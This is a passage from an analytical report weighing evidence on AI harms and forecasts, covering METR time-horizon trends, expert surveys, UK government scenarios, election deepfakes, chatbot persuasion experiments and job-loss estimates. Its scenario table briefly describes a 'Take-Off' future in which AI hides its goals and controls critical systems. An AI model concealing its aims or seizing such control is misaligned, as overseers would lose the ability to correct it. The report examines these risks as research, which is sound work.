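| Audits | Present harm | How often a system makes mistakes or treats groups differently when tested | How many people it has hurt in everyday use |
| Court cases | Present harm | Facts that both sides had a chance to dispute | Harms that victims never sued over or settled privately |
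| Surveys of victims | Present harm | How many people say they were harmed, including those who told nobody else | Whether AI was the cause, which victims may not know |
| Capability tests | Forecast | What a current model can do on set tasks | Whether anyone will misuse the ability |
| Uplift studies | Forecast | How much better people do a task with a model than without it | Whether real attackers would do as well as the volunteers |
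| Trends | Forecast | How fast something measurable has changed | Whether the change will continue or lead to harm |
| Expert surveys | Forecast | What informed people believe and how far they disagree | Whether they are right |
| Scenarios | Forecast | Whether a plan would cope with a particular future | How likely that future is |
| Analogy | Forecast | That a similar process has happened elsewhere | Whether AI is similar in the ways that matter |

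When a harm has already happened, every step needed to cause it has occurred, and investigators can work backwards from the result. Evidence for a forecast usually covers only one or two of those steps. Capability tests and uplift studies provide a lot of evidence about ability, some about how people might use it to cause harm, and almost none about how many people want to.

Evidence of present harm also has gaps. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image may not know about it or may not want to report it. Companies also hold many of the relevant records. Even when the harm is plain, its cause is often uncertain. A graduate may be unable to find work because of AI, a weak economy or employers that hired too many people the year before.

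Incident counts need to be compared with the amount of use. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 200 million in mid-2024 and 800 million in late 2025. If recorded harms from ChatGPT had quadrupled over that period, the rate per user would have stayed the same, though four times as many people would have been hurt.

Both kinds of claim also need a comparison with what would have happened without AI. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. If a chatbot writes a fraudster a script that a search engine would have found in a minute, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. Suppose 2 in 100 attempts at some crime succeed without a model and 3 in 100 succeed with one. The model has increased the success rate by half, or by one success per hundred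 attempts. Both descriptions are accurate, so campaigners and companies can each cite the one that supports their position.

An uplift study measures marginal risk by giving one group of people a model and another group only existing tools. Its result depends on which tools count as existing. The Government Office for Science reports that a downloadable model of similar ability appears about three months after a leading closed model. A developer can then argue that its next model adds little to what anyone can already download. That might be true of every release while the help available to criminals keeps growing. Researchers would notice the growth only if they compared each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before ChatGPT. A study that measures only success rates will also miss beginners who would never have tried without a model.

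### From a measured trend to a harm

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known trends in AI capabilities. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. The usual reliability is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

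*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new and harder set of tasks and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that November, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours amounts to five doublings in 20 months.

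The speed of this trend is better established than any one model's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

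The amount of progress in each doubling of the time horizon also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The more recent gains, which are on long tasks, are therefore more impressive than the early ones.

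Even specialists find the trend hard to predict. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

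Much less is known about work that is hard to check automatically. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff score the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined several measures of progress and found that the speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can use that check in training.

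Performance in ordinary work seems to lag further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At 80% reliability, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores from another index into METR-style horizons. Some of the tasks staff give a model may also be impossible. These two problems probably don't explain the whole gap, but they make its exact size uncertain.

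A forecaster who predicts an engineered pandemic or a crippled power grid from METR's trend has to assume that the trend will continue and that skill at checkable software tasks carries over to the harmful task. The forecaster also has to decide whether 50% reliability is enough. It is enough for a criminal who can keep trying without penalty, because ten independent attempts at even odds give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. But a plan with ten steps that must all work the first time has a 0.1% chance of success at the same reliability. The harm also requires that somebody makes the attempt, that the safeguards fail, and that defenders with access to the same models are too slow. METR's measurements are evidence about ability, and the forecaster has to argue for the other conditions separately.

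### How reliable are expert probabilities?

When there is nothing to measure, policymakers often ask experts for a date or a probability. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for a 2023 paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Their estimates for when artificial general intelligence might arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. In surveys between 2011 and 2022, the estimated date for a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. The office warned that such surveys use different definitions, often have small samples and may attract people with strong views.

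It also pointed out that many of the experts who thought AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that companies need people to believe their models are powerful to attract investment. But it acknowledged that people inside those companies may know more about what the next models will do.

The office wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out existential risk and that many experts considered it "highly unlikely". In a companion paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, that phrase means a probability of 10–20%. The experts may have meant something far smaller, but a reader can't tell, and for human extinction the difference between 10% and 0.01% is enormous.

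People trust weather forecasters because anyone can check whether it rains on about three in ten of the days when they give a 30% chance. Nobody can build that kind of record for forecasts of extinction. The companion paper offers a modest substitute, because it gave graded likelihoods for events by a date that has now passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

The paper's clearest forecasts came true. Its officials thought development was unlikely to slow, and it didn't. They thought open models were highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025, and open models stayed slightly behind. They also thought AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. That forecast held too, but only narrowly. In 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which it said AI did 80–90% of the work.

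This is a good result, but it is a weak test of the officials' forecasting. "Unlikely" meant 25–35% on their scale, so the absence of a fully automated attack doesn't prove them right, just as an attack would not have proved them wrong. Checking whether they use such terms accurately would take dozens of forecasts. The deadline was also loose, since the paper refers in different places to 2025 and to "the next 18 months". Other statements could hardly have turned out false, such as the claim that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026.

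The officials also wrote that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. By 2026 the Government Office for Science had described several high-profile cases of harm to people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, a risk that was not among the significant ones in the companion paper.

### Scenarios that come without probabilities

In its 2023 work, the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for the world in 2030. It started with five questions it considered important and uncertain, about AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and relations between countries. For each question, it described two extreme but plausible answers, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that were contradictory or seemed implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and the office wrote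 a story for each.

Officials use the scenarios to test policies. For example, a department planning a retraining scheme can ask whether the scheme would cope if AI displaced a large share of office workers by 2030. It needs to know only whether the scheme would fail and how serious the failure would be, not how likely the displacement is. The office gives no likelihoods and states that the scenarios are not predictions.

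The office published a revision in June 2026 because AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown, and international politics had changed. It rewrote its account of the evidence and made the effect on jobs a separate, sixth question so that readers would not confuse how widely people use AI with how many jobs it replaces. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every question.

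| 2026 scenario | The world in 2030 | Closest 2023 scenario, and what changed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and organisations limit what AI may do alone | *AI Disappoints*. Adoption falls from 2 to 1, now the lowest level the office finds plausible |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but downloadable models nearly catch up and criminals use them widely | *AI Wild West*. Capability falls from 3 to 1, to represent a slowdown |
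| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, people still supervise it, and the economy booms | New, to balance risks with opportunities |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do most remote work and displaces a large share of cognitive workers | *AI Disrupts the Workforce*. Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because mass displacement requires most firms to use AI |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, hides its goals and controls critical systems | *AI on a Knife Edge*. Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 |

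Most of the fall in the safety score comes from editing rather than from a loss of confidence in AI companies' ability to control their systems. The office merged *AI on a Knife Edge* with another 2023 scenario, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which already scored 1 for safety. Not all the old and new scores can be compared directly, because the office measures them against the present. A capability score of 1 in 2026 still means AI substantially better than that year's models. The scoring is also inconsistent, since *Slow Burn* gets 2 for access in the list of changes but 3 in the scenario itself.

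The office had a more substantial reason for dropping the title *AI Disappoints*: it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. Even if the most advanced abilities took longer to arrive, it reasoned that companies could keep finding uses for the models they already had. In the office's most pessimistic scenario for AI progress, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

The 2026 document contains predictions despite the disclaimer. The office says that capabilities will continue to increase and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. It also warns of "potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", but leaves out the earlier remark that many experts thought such harms highly unlikely, and doesn't say whether expert opinion had changed.

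The office left British policy out of its scenarios so that officials could use them to test policies. Its warnings about what could happen "without government intervention" are therefore difficult to check later. If Britain acts on a warning and nothing bad happens, the warning may have been mistaken or the policy may have worked.

### Ursula von der Leyen and human reasoning

In February 2025 the president of the European Commission told an AI summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On 20 May, at a conference on the EU budget, she presented the forecast as the Commission's own. She said that the officials who negotiated the current budget had not expected AI to approach human reasoning until about 2050, and added: "Now we expect this to happen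 already next year." In the speech, which the business association EACCNY published, she used AI as an example of why the EU needed a more flexible budget. Officials had allocated 90% of the money in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020.

The 2050 date has some support because it falls within the range of dates in the surveys that the British office reviewed. But those surveys were about human-level AI, and a model can approach human reasoning long before it reaches human level. Part of the 24-year change may come from comparing two different milestones.

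Researchers asked the Commission what the new date was based on. According to their open letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, the Commission took a long time to disclose that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. All three run companies that profit when people expect rapid progress.

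Seventy-three scientists signed the letter, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published on 10 November 2025 (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called von der Leyen's claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' comments as marketing. They asked her to retract the claim and seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*), and warned that baseless hype was contributing to a speculative bubble (The National, 2025). A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures. In *AI hype is steering EU policy off course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued that similar speculation had entered the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says the next generation of models is expected to bring a leap in capabilities.

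One reader of *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was more charitable. The reader thought that von der Leyen was simply adjusting to what experts had told her, and that "approaching" human level was a reasonable description.

At the end of 2026, the year von der Leyen named, her forecast looks much better than the scientists' description of it. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In June, the Government Office for Science had written that AI surpassed experts in certain fields. Models are still weaker than people at some work that requires judgement, so they haven't matched human reasoning in general, but she said only that they would approach it. She never defined human reasoning, which makes the forecast easier to defend.

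The scientists' complaint about evidence is still valid. The views of three executives with an interest in the answer are a poor basis for an official forecast, even if they turn out to be right, and the public learned who the executives were only after a lengthy request. The Commission had a better source in METR's first time horizons, which were published two months before the budget speech with a method that outsiders could examine and dispute.

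## Have the fears about elections and jobs been borne out?

Forecasts about elections and jobs are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because elections fall on known dates and governments count jobs every month. By December 2026, nobody had shown that AI decided a national election, and American unemployment was 4%. The most alarming forecasts about both had therefore not come true, though this is much weaker evidence about whether they eventually will.

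### What senators heard about elections

In May 2023 senators worried that AI could be used to manipulate voters, as well as to make fakes like Richard Blumenthal's cloned voice. In the transcript Hendrix published, Josh Hawley cited a paper in which a language model, trained on the news a group of people read, predicted how that group would answer opinion surveys. He asked what would happen when campaigns or foreign governments used such predictions to steer undecided voters. Sam Altman replied that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people one at a time was among his greatest concerns, and that an election was coming the next year. Gary Marcus said models would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", that outsiders would use them to affect American elections, and that "democracy itself is threatened".

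Altman also made a more hopeful forecast. He said Photoshop had fooled people for a while, until they learned that images might be doctored. He expected the same with AI, "but on steroids".

The first prominent American case came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording for a political consultant. According to PolitiFact, the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Regulators fined the consultant $6 million, and a jury acquitted him of felony charges in 2025. Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes in April 2024, where New Hampshire's secretary of state testified.

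These warnings contain two claims. The first is that fake recordings and images will deceive large numbers of voters, and the second is that models will persuade people to change their minds. The only deadline anyone gave was the 2024 election, and nobody said how many votes would have to change for the warnings to count as correct.

### The fakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the claim about deception against all 78 cases in a database that WIRED magazine had compiled from elections around the world in 2024. For each case, they judged whether anyone intended to deceive and, if so, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

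Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. Some were parodies, and others were chatbots giving wrong answers to sincere questions. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, they seemed to be trying to improve their material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and told them it was a clone. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the other 35 were attempts at political deception.

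Any of the deceptive items could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, and people were already making fakes without AI. Among the false claims it recorded about the American election, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by relabelling old footage, seven times as often as AI content. In India, someone removed the word "not" from a speech so that an opposition leader appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

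Kapoor and Narayanan argue that misinformation was never limited mainly by the supply of falsehoods. People look for claims that fit what they already believe and are hard to fool with claims that don't, so more fakes would mostly compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. Before 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, and the year went much as they expected.

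The review is good evidence about the deepfakes that journalists noticed, but it misses any that nobody noticed, and AI-written text is particularly hard to spot. The count also depends on who compiles it. The German Marshall Fund's list, which starts a few months earlier, has 133 entries. The cost comparison also works better for a single recording than for the one-on-one conversations that worried Altman. A voice actor can imitate Biden once for a few hundred dollars, but no campaign could hire enough people to hold a different conversation with each of a million voters.

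Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, got similar results with a different method. In the first of their 2024 reports titled *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, they looked at 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024 and identified AI interference in 19. The count is low partly because many of those elections had not yet taken place. They later searched for AI content that went viral and found 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They saw no sign that any of it changed a result, but a search for viral posts will miss what people share in private groups.

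AI had some effect on the American campaign. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed to stir up partisan hostility quite effectively and helped to entrench misleading ideas about candidates. But the security specialist Bruce Schneier pointed out that AI did not drive either of two major false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes.

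Deception was rare even though the tools were cheap. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which drew on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate instead of attacking one, to limit legal and reputational damage. Better technology may not change much if deepfakes don't work, but if campaigns were holding back for fear of embarrassment, their behaviour could change as soon as AI advertisements became normal.

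### Can a chatbot change a vote?

Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 tested the fear that Hawley and Altman discussed, persuasion in conversation, which none of these counts measured.

About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbot which candidate to support and measured each person's preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television advertisements. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters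 moved by around 10 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions to fill the conversation with facts and evidence made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive set-up moved people who had disagreed with a position about 26 points towards it, but it also made more false claims.

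The evidence gives less support to the part of Hawley's warning about personal data. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average. If that holds outside the laboratory, the danger comes mainly from a model's ability to produce plausible arguments on any subject for as long as the voter keeps talking, and a campaign would gain little from knowing everything about the voter beforehand.

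These effects are large for political persuasion, but the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations. A real campaign has to get voters to start one, and its opponents will respond and can use the same tools. A four-point shift on a preference scale also doesn't mean that 4% of people will vote differently, since most of those who shifted still preferred their original candidate.

### The 2026 midterms

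Campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 political advertisements that had been made or altered with AI and shown by early September, at a cost of just under $80 million, up from 33 advertisements and about $20 million in May. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) put the totals by October at 220 advertisements and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Researchers may have looked harder for such advertisements in 2026, but that could hardly explain a 2,700-fold increase in spending.

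Republican candidates and groups paid for 80% of the advertisements in the September count, and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11%. Viewers saw no disclaimer about the AI in 69% of the advertisements, and Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule required one. The project finds advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and its own coders, so it certainly misses some. Its total also includes both fabricated speeches and harmless uses of AI imagery, so it shows how common AI has become in campaigns but is a poor measure of deception.

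Some of the content was plainly fabricated. The group Citizens for Sanity released six AI-generated advertisements mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact reported that in one of them, a lifelike fake of Talarico said "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Another sponsor's advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

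Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country. He might have won by more without the advertisements, so his win doesn't show that they had no effect. Republicans used AI most and suffered heavy losses, but voters had many other reasons to oppose them that year, so comparing the parties' results can't isolate the effect of AI either. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

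Foreign governments used the models too. In October OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who said the stories read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. This complicates the argument that distribution limits misinformation more than production does. The operatives got distribution by producing stories good enough for editors to publish, although nobody has shown that the stories changed readers' minds.

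Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud. Most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

Voters mostly did not ask chatbots for political advice. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also describe an analysis of two collections of chatbot conversations, in which people asked for facts much more often than for an opinion about whom to support. A separate audit found that answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92–95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. The errors are a real problem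 for anyone who misses a deadline because of them, but the problem is unreliable software, which Marcus also raised in 2023, rather than persuasion.

The 8% figure leaves out people who see AI answers without asking for them. Xinhua described a survey in which about 40% of voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Consultants in both parties now study which sources models use, and one left-wing group sells campaigns a tool for shaping models' answers about candidates. Marcus warned in 2023 that whoever chose a model's training data would have "enormous unseen influence". He was thinking of AI companies, but by 2026 campaigns outside those companies were trying to get some of that influence too.

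### Few visible effects do not mean a small risk

Researchers have looked for elections that AI visibly disrupted and have found very few. This is strong evidence against Marcus's claim if he meant that AI would overwhelm democracy by 2024. It is weaker evidence against smaller effects, because a small effect could change the result of a close election and still be too small to distinguish from noise.

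Chatbots could decide a close election without having a visible effect. If 8% of voters discussed an election with chatbots that favoured one candidate, and one in 20 of them switched to that candidate as a result, 0.4% of all voters would switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would move by 0.8 points. That is enough to reverse a race decided by half a point, but too small to detect in opinion polls, which are often wrong by several points. There is no evidence that any widely used chatbot promoted a candidate like this in 2026.

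The counts also give little information about people who stop believing real recordings. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that experts were worried about this as well as about the fakes themselves. Marcus had described an early form of the problem, in which defendants were starting to claim in court that genuine evidence was fabricated. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the danger is real but set it aside as a different problem. When Altman made his comparison with Photoshop, he didn't mention that a public that has learned to doubt images will also doubt real ones.

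### From a nightmare to a number

Blumenthal told the May 2023 hearing that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers, but he didn't say when this might happen. His witnesses disagreed about both the effect on jobs and its timing. Altman expected GPT-4 to fully automate some jobs and create better ones, and stressed that it was "good at doing tasks, not jobs". Christina Montgomery of IBM thought AI would change every job and eliminate some. Marcus thought artificial general intelligence would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, but said nobody knew whether that would take 10 years or 100.

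Forecasts with deadlines came two years later, in May 2025, when Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. On 6 October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the committee's minority staff. It stated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described the possible damage to workers as central to Democrats' case in the debate over regulating AI.

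The exact figure is 97 million, close to two thirds of the roughly 150 million jobs in the government's 2023 occupational statistics. The staff started with a federal database of 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations. They asked OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to rate each task over the next ten years as impossible to automate, possible to automate with a person involved, partly automatable or fully automatable. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation.

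An occupation might have four core tasks, each with a weight of two, and two supplementary tasks, each with a weight of one. If the model rates two core tasks and one supplementary task as fully automatable and the rest as impossible to automate, the occupation scores 5 out of 10. The simplest way to convert that score into job losses would remove half the workers. The staff don't give the formula they used, so an outsider can't reproduce the total or see how much it depends on the conversion.

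The weakest part of the method is its conversion of Altman's tasks into jobs. If software does half of an accountant's work, 50 accountants at a firm can serve the clients who used to need 100. Whether the other 50 lose their jobs depends partly on demand. Cheaper accounting may attract more clients, and the firm would need 75 accountants if demand rose by half and all 100 if it doubled. The method leaves out demand, wages, the cost of installing the technology, regulation and any new occupations, so at best it estimates the gross number of jobs replaced, not how many people would be unemployed.

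The ratings are a language model's guesses about future technology, and collecting 15,638 of them doesn't make the total reliable in the way that surveying 15,638 independent experts might. If GPT-4.1 is too optimistic about robots, the same error will appear in thousands of ratings. That would greatly affect the total, because fast-food workers, freight movers, shelf stockers and janitors account for 9.4 million of the lost jobs, and their work includes physical tasks that a chatbot can't do. The staff defined the technology to include automated machines, so the total is not a forecast about generative AI alone, although people who read news of a "ChatGPT-based" analysis could easily think it is.

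The report is more careful in some places than its headline. The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result one possible future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. They were less careful when they wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide "loss" of 300 million full-time jobs. The bank had said that AI could expose the equivalent of that many jobs to automation, and an exposed job may change a lot without disappearing.

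The method can support a rough ranking of the occupations whose tasks look easiest to automate. Such a ranking is useful for deciding where to send retraining money, and it doesn't require the 97 million figure that made the news. The staff's remedies included a 32-hour week, a tax on robots and better unemployment insurance. This makes the report unusual, since hardly any speaker in the study of 33 parliaments proposed compensating people for work lost to AI.

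### What has happened to employment

The newest American figures look weak, but not like the start of a collapse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 while the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and the Labor Department removed 78,000 from its earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Jobs and unemployment can fall together because they are measured by different surveys, one of employers and one of households, and because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

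A loss of 6,000 jobs is far smaller than the survey's monthly margin of error, which exceeds 100,000. The gap between the forecast and the result is more interesting, but AI is only one possible reason for it. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation, which discourage hiring with or without AI.

Researchers have found the clearest sign of an effect among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracked employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The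 comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole company at once, so a shrinking firm wouldn't produce this result. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

The timing casts doubt on this explanation. Employment began to fall around the time of ChatGPT's release, when few businesses had put it to use. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree. Junior staff often suffer first when a company stops hiring, whatever the reason.

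Other studies found little effect on jobs. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American economy had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers and the internet. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1%.

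These findings are compatible, because a large fall in employment among the youngest workers in a few occupations would barely change an average across all ages or the whole economy. If a million people work in the affected group and 13% of the jobs disappear, 130,000 people are looking for something else. That is less than 0.1% of the American labour force, and many of them will find other work or go back to college. The unemployment rate is therefore useful for detecting a general collapse in employment, but it is a poor measure of whether graduates can start a career.

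All three studies also describe AI as it was in 2025 or earlier, and the time horizons METR measures have lengthened greatly since then. Evidence that weaker models had little effect is useful, but it doesn't show that stronger models will also have little effect.

### Why employers' explanations mislead

Another way to look for an effect is to count the layoffs that companies blame on AI. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to AI about 55,000, or a little under 5%, of the 1.2 million job cuts that American employers announced in 2025. The count could be too high or too low.

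Executives have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because investors see replacing staff with software as modern and hiring too many people as bad management. They also have reasons not to mention AI, such as objections from unions, customers and senators. A company that uses AI to avoid hiring has no layoffs to announce. If the payroll study is right, much of the damage to young workers would come from reduced hiring and would not appear in the layoff count.

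Some of the layoffs listed in the Sanders report are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The report puts companies' statements about AI beside the number of jobs they cut, under a heading that describes them as using "artificial labor" while laying off workers. It lists 70,000 jobs cut at Walmart over five years, a period that began before ChatGPT existed. The statement beside Meta's 21,000 layoffs since 2022 is about investing in AI and doesn't mention replacing anyone. JPMorgan Chase is a better example. The bank told investors that it expected to cut its operations staff by about 10% over five years while business grew by more than 25%, and named AI tools as part of the reason. This is still a plan, and its outcome can be checked in 2030.

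The staff also proposed amending the law that makes employers give notice of large layoffs, so that employers would have to report when automation causes a layoff. This would produce more records, but it would still rely on employers to say why they let people go and would miss the jobs they never advertised.

### A ten-year forecast after fourteen months

Supporters of the 97 million figure can reply that it is far too early to judge, because the ten years end in October 2035. If the losses arrived evenly, about 9.7 million jobs would have gone in the first year alone, and the statistics show no loss of that size. But new technologies rarely spread evenly. If the number of jobs lost doubled every year, the total could be the same with far fewer losses in the first year.

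| By October | Jobs lost if the pace is even | Jobs lost if the pace doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.7 million | 0.1 million |
| 2028 | 29 million | 0.7 million |
| 2030 | 49 million | 2.9 million |
| 2033 | 78 million | 24 million |
| 2035 | 97 million | 97 million |

On the doubling path, about 95,000 jobs disappear in the first year. Nobody would notice, because American employers lay off around 20 million people in an ordinary year. Today's figures are therefore strong evidence against the even path but almost no evidence against the doubling path. Half of the losses on the doubling path would come in the final year, when a warning would be of little use.

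The reply explains why the forecast can't be called wrong yet, but it gives no reason to believe the forecast. The statistics would look just as normal whether AI were going to replace 5 million jobs by 2035 or none. A forecaster who expects a late surge could say what should happen first, for instance that employment in customer service will fall by a quarter before 2029. The Sanders report predicts that 83% of customer service jobs could go within the decade, but it includes no earlier predictions to check.

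Amodei's forecast is easier to check because a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work, which would be visible in the monthly figures whatever reasons employers gave. Unemployment was far below 10% in May 2026, the early end of his range, and the late end is May 2030.

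## Have AI models made biological and cyber attacks easier?

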